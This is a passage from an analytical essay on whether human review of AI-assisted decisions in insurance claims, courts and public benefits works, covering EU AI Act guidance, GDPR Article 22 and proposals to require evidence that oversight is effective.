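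Human involvement makes some systems easier to use legally, since Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision that a person has genuinely made. Under the AI Act, however, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of software that recommends whether a court should admit a case. Such software remains high-risk even if court staff review the recommendation later. The guidelines are not binding, and Jones Day expected the final version before the rules take effect (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

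Some of the Commission's examples rely on a reviewer. Software that summarizes medical reports for a public benefits decision can fall outside the high-risk rules because the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. If the case handler reads only the summary, nobody will notice what it left out, and the software will have avoided the rules because of a check that didn't happen.

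The fifth step has less support in the American insurance cases. Patients accused Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the physicians who signed the denials, of breaking promises that clinicians would decide. KFF also describes a federal case against a claims administrator accused of denying claims in bulk without individual review. That case ended with a fund to compensate patients. In these cases, the lack of review gave people grounds to hold a company responsible. People can also shift blame from themselves to the software, as some judges whom Esthappan interviewed did when they cited high scores to defend harsh decisions.

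### Replies in defense of review

Some defenders of human review argue that it improves accuracy by adding information the AI doesn't have, and the experiments with suppliers support this. A law that relies on this argument should make sure the reviewer learns something the AI doesn't know, rather than only requiring a second look at the same file. The right in Article 22 to express a point of view helps to some extent, because the person affected can supply a missing fact.

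The right to be heard can also matter when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. The man who missed court because he was in hospital has reason to want someone to listen to his explanation before jailing him, even if judges who hear such explanations make as many mistakes as the formula. He wants a decision about his own conduct, and the formula treats everyone who missed a court date alike. But a hearing is of little use to him if the judge has already decided, as judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally had.

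An insurer could instead let the AI decide and then hear anyone who objects. This would require fewer reviewers, but it would protect only people who know they can object and are well enough to do so. Most patients whose insurers refused them skilled nursing care, for example, didn't appeal. If fairness requires hearing the patient before care stops, a right to appeal afterward is a poor substitute.

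Defenders also argue that human review leaves someone answerable for the decision. A physician can lose a license, and a judge must give reasons that a higher court can examine. Software can't be punished, though the company using it can. Holding the reviewer answerable is useful only if the reviewer has enough time to form a judgment and enough authority to act on it. Otherwise the law would hold the reviewer responsible for a decision made, in effect, by whoever designed the system or set the workload.

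These benefits may justify some loss of accuracy. If review makes one more decision in a hundred wrong, an insurer handling 10,000 claims will make 100 more mistakes. A legislature could decide that a hearing for everyone justifies the extra mistakes, but it would need to know how many there are. It might also find a way to provide the same benefit with fewer mistakes, such as letting patients speak to a physician who can send a denied claim back for a new decision.

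### Requiring proof that review works

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the patient or defendant, who now usually has to show that a review was inadequate, often without access to the records.

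An insurer could provide the evidence by comparing the AI alone with the AI and a physician on claims that independent experts had labeled. The physician described earlier corrects 40% of the errors of an AI that is right 90% of the time, and wrongly changes 3% of its correct findings. The insurer would need about 3,100 labeled claims for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that she improves on the AI. A large insurer could collect that many. A county court with one bail judge would struggle to collect enough cases, and selective labels would make its results harder to interpret, so courts might have to pool their cases.

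Regulators could start by requiring better records. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025), a bill on insurance claims, included a requirement that qualified people make denials and a duty to keep certain records. If those records included the AI's finding, the reviewer's decision and the reasons for any override, a regulator could have independent experts judge a random sample. Planting known errors among the files would also show how many of them reviewers catch, but not how many correct findings reviewers wrongly change.

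A law requiring proof that human review works would also have to specify what happens when the review fails the test. Green's approach would stop the agency from adopting the algorithm, but that would make decisions less accurate if people make even more mistakes without it. Letting the AI decide alone might be more accurate still, but Article 22 and many of the American laws would forbid it, and the people affected would lose the chance to be heard by a person. The organization could instead change the review, for example by giving physicians more time or sending them different cases, and test it again.
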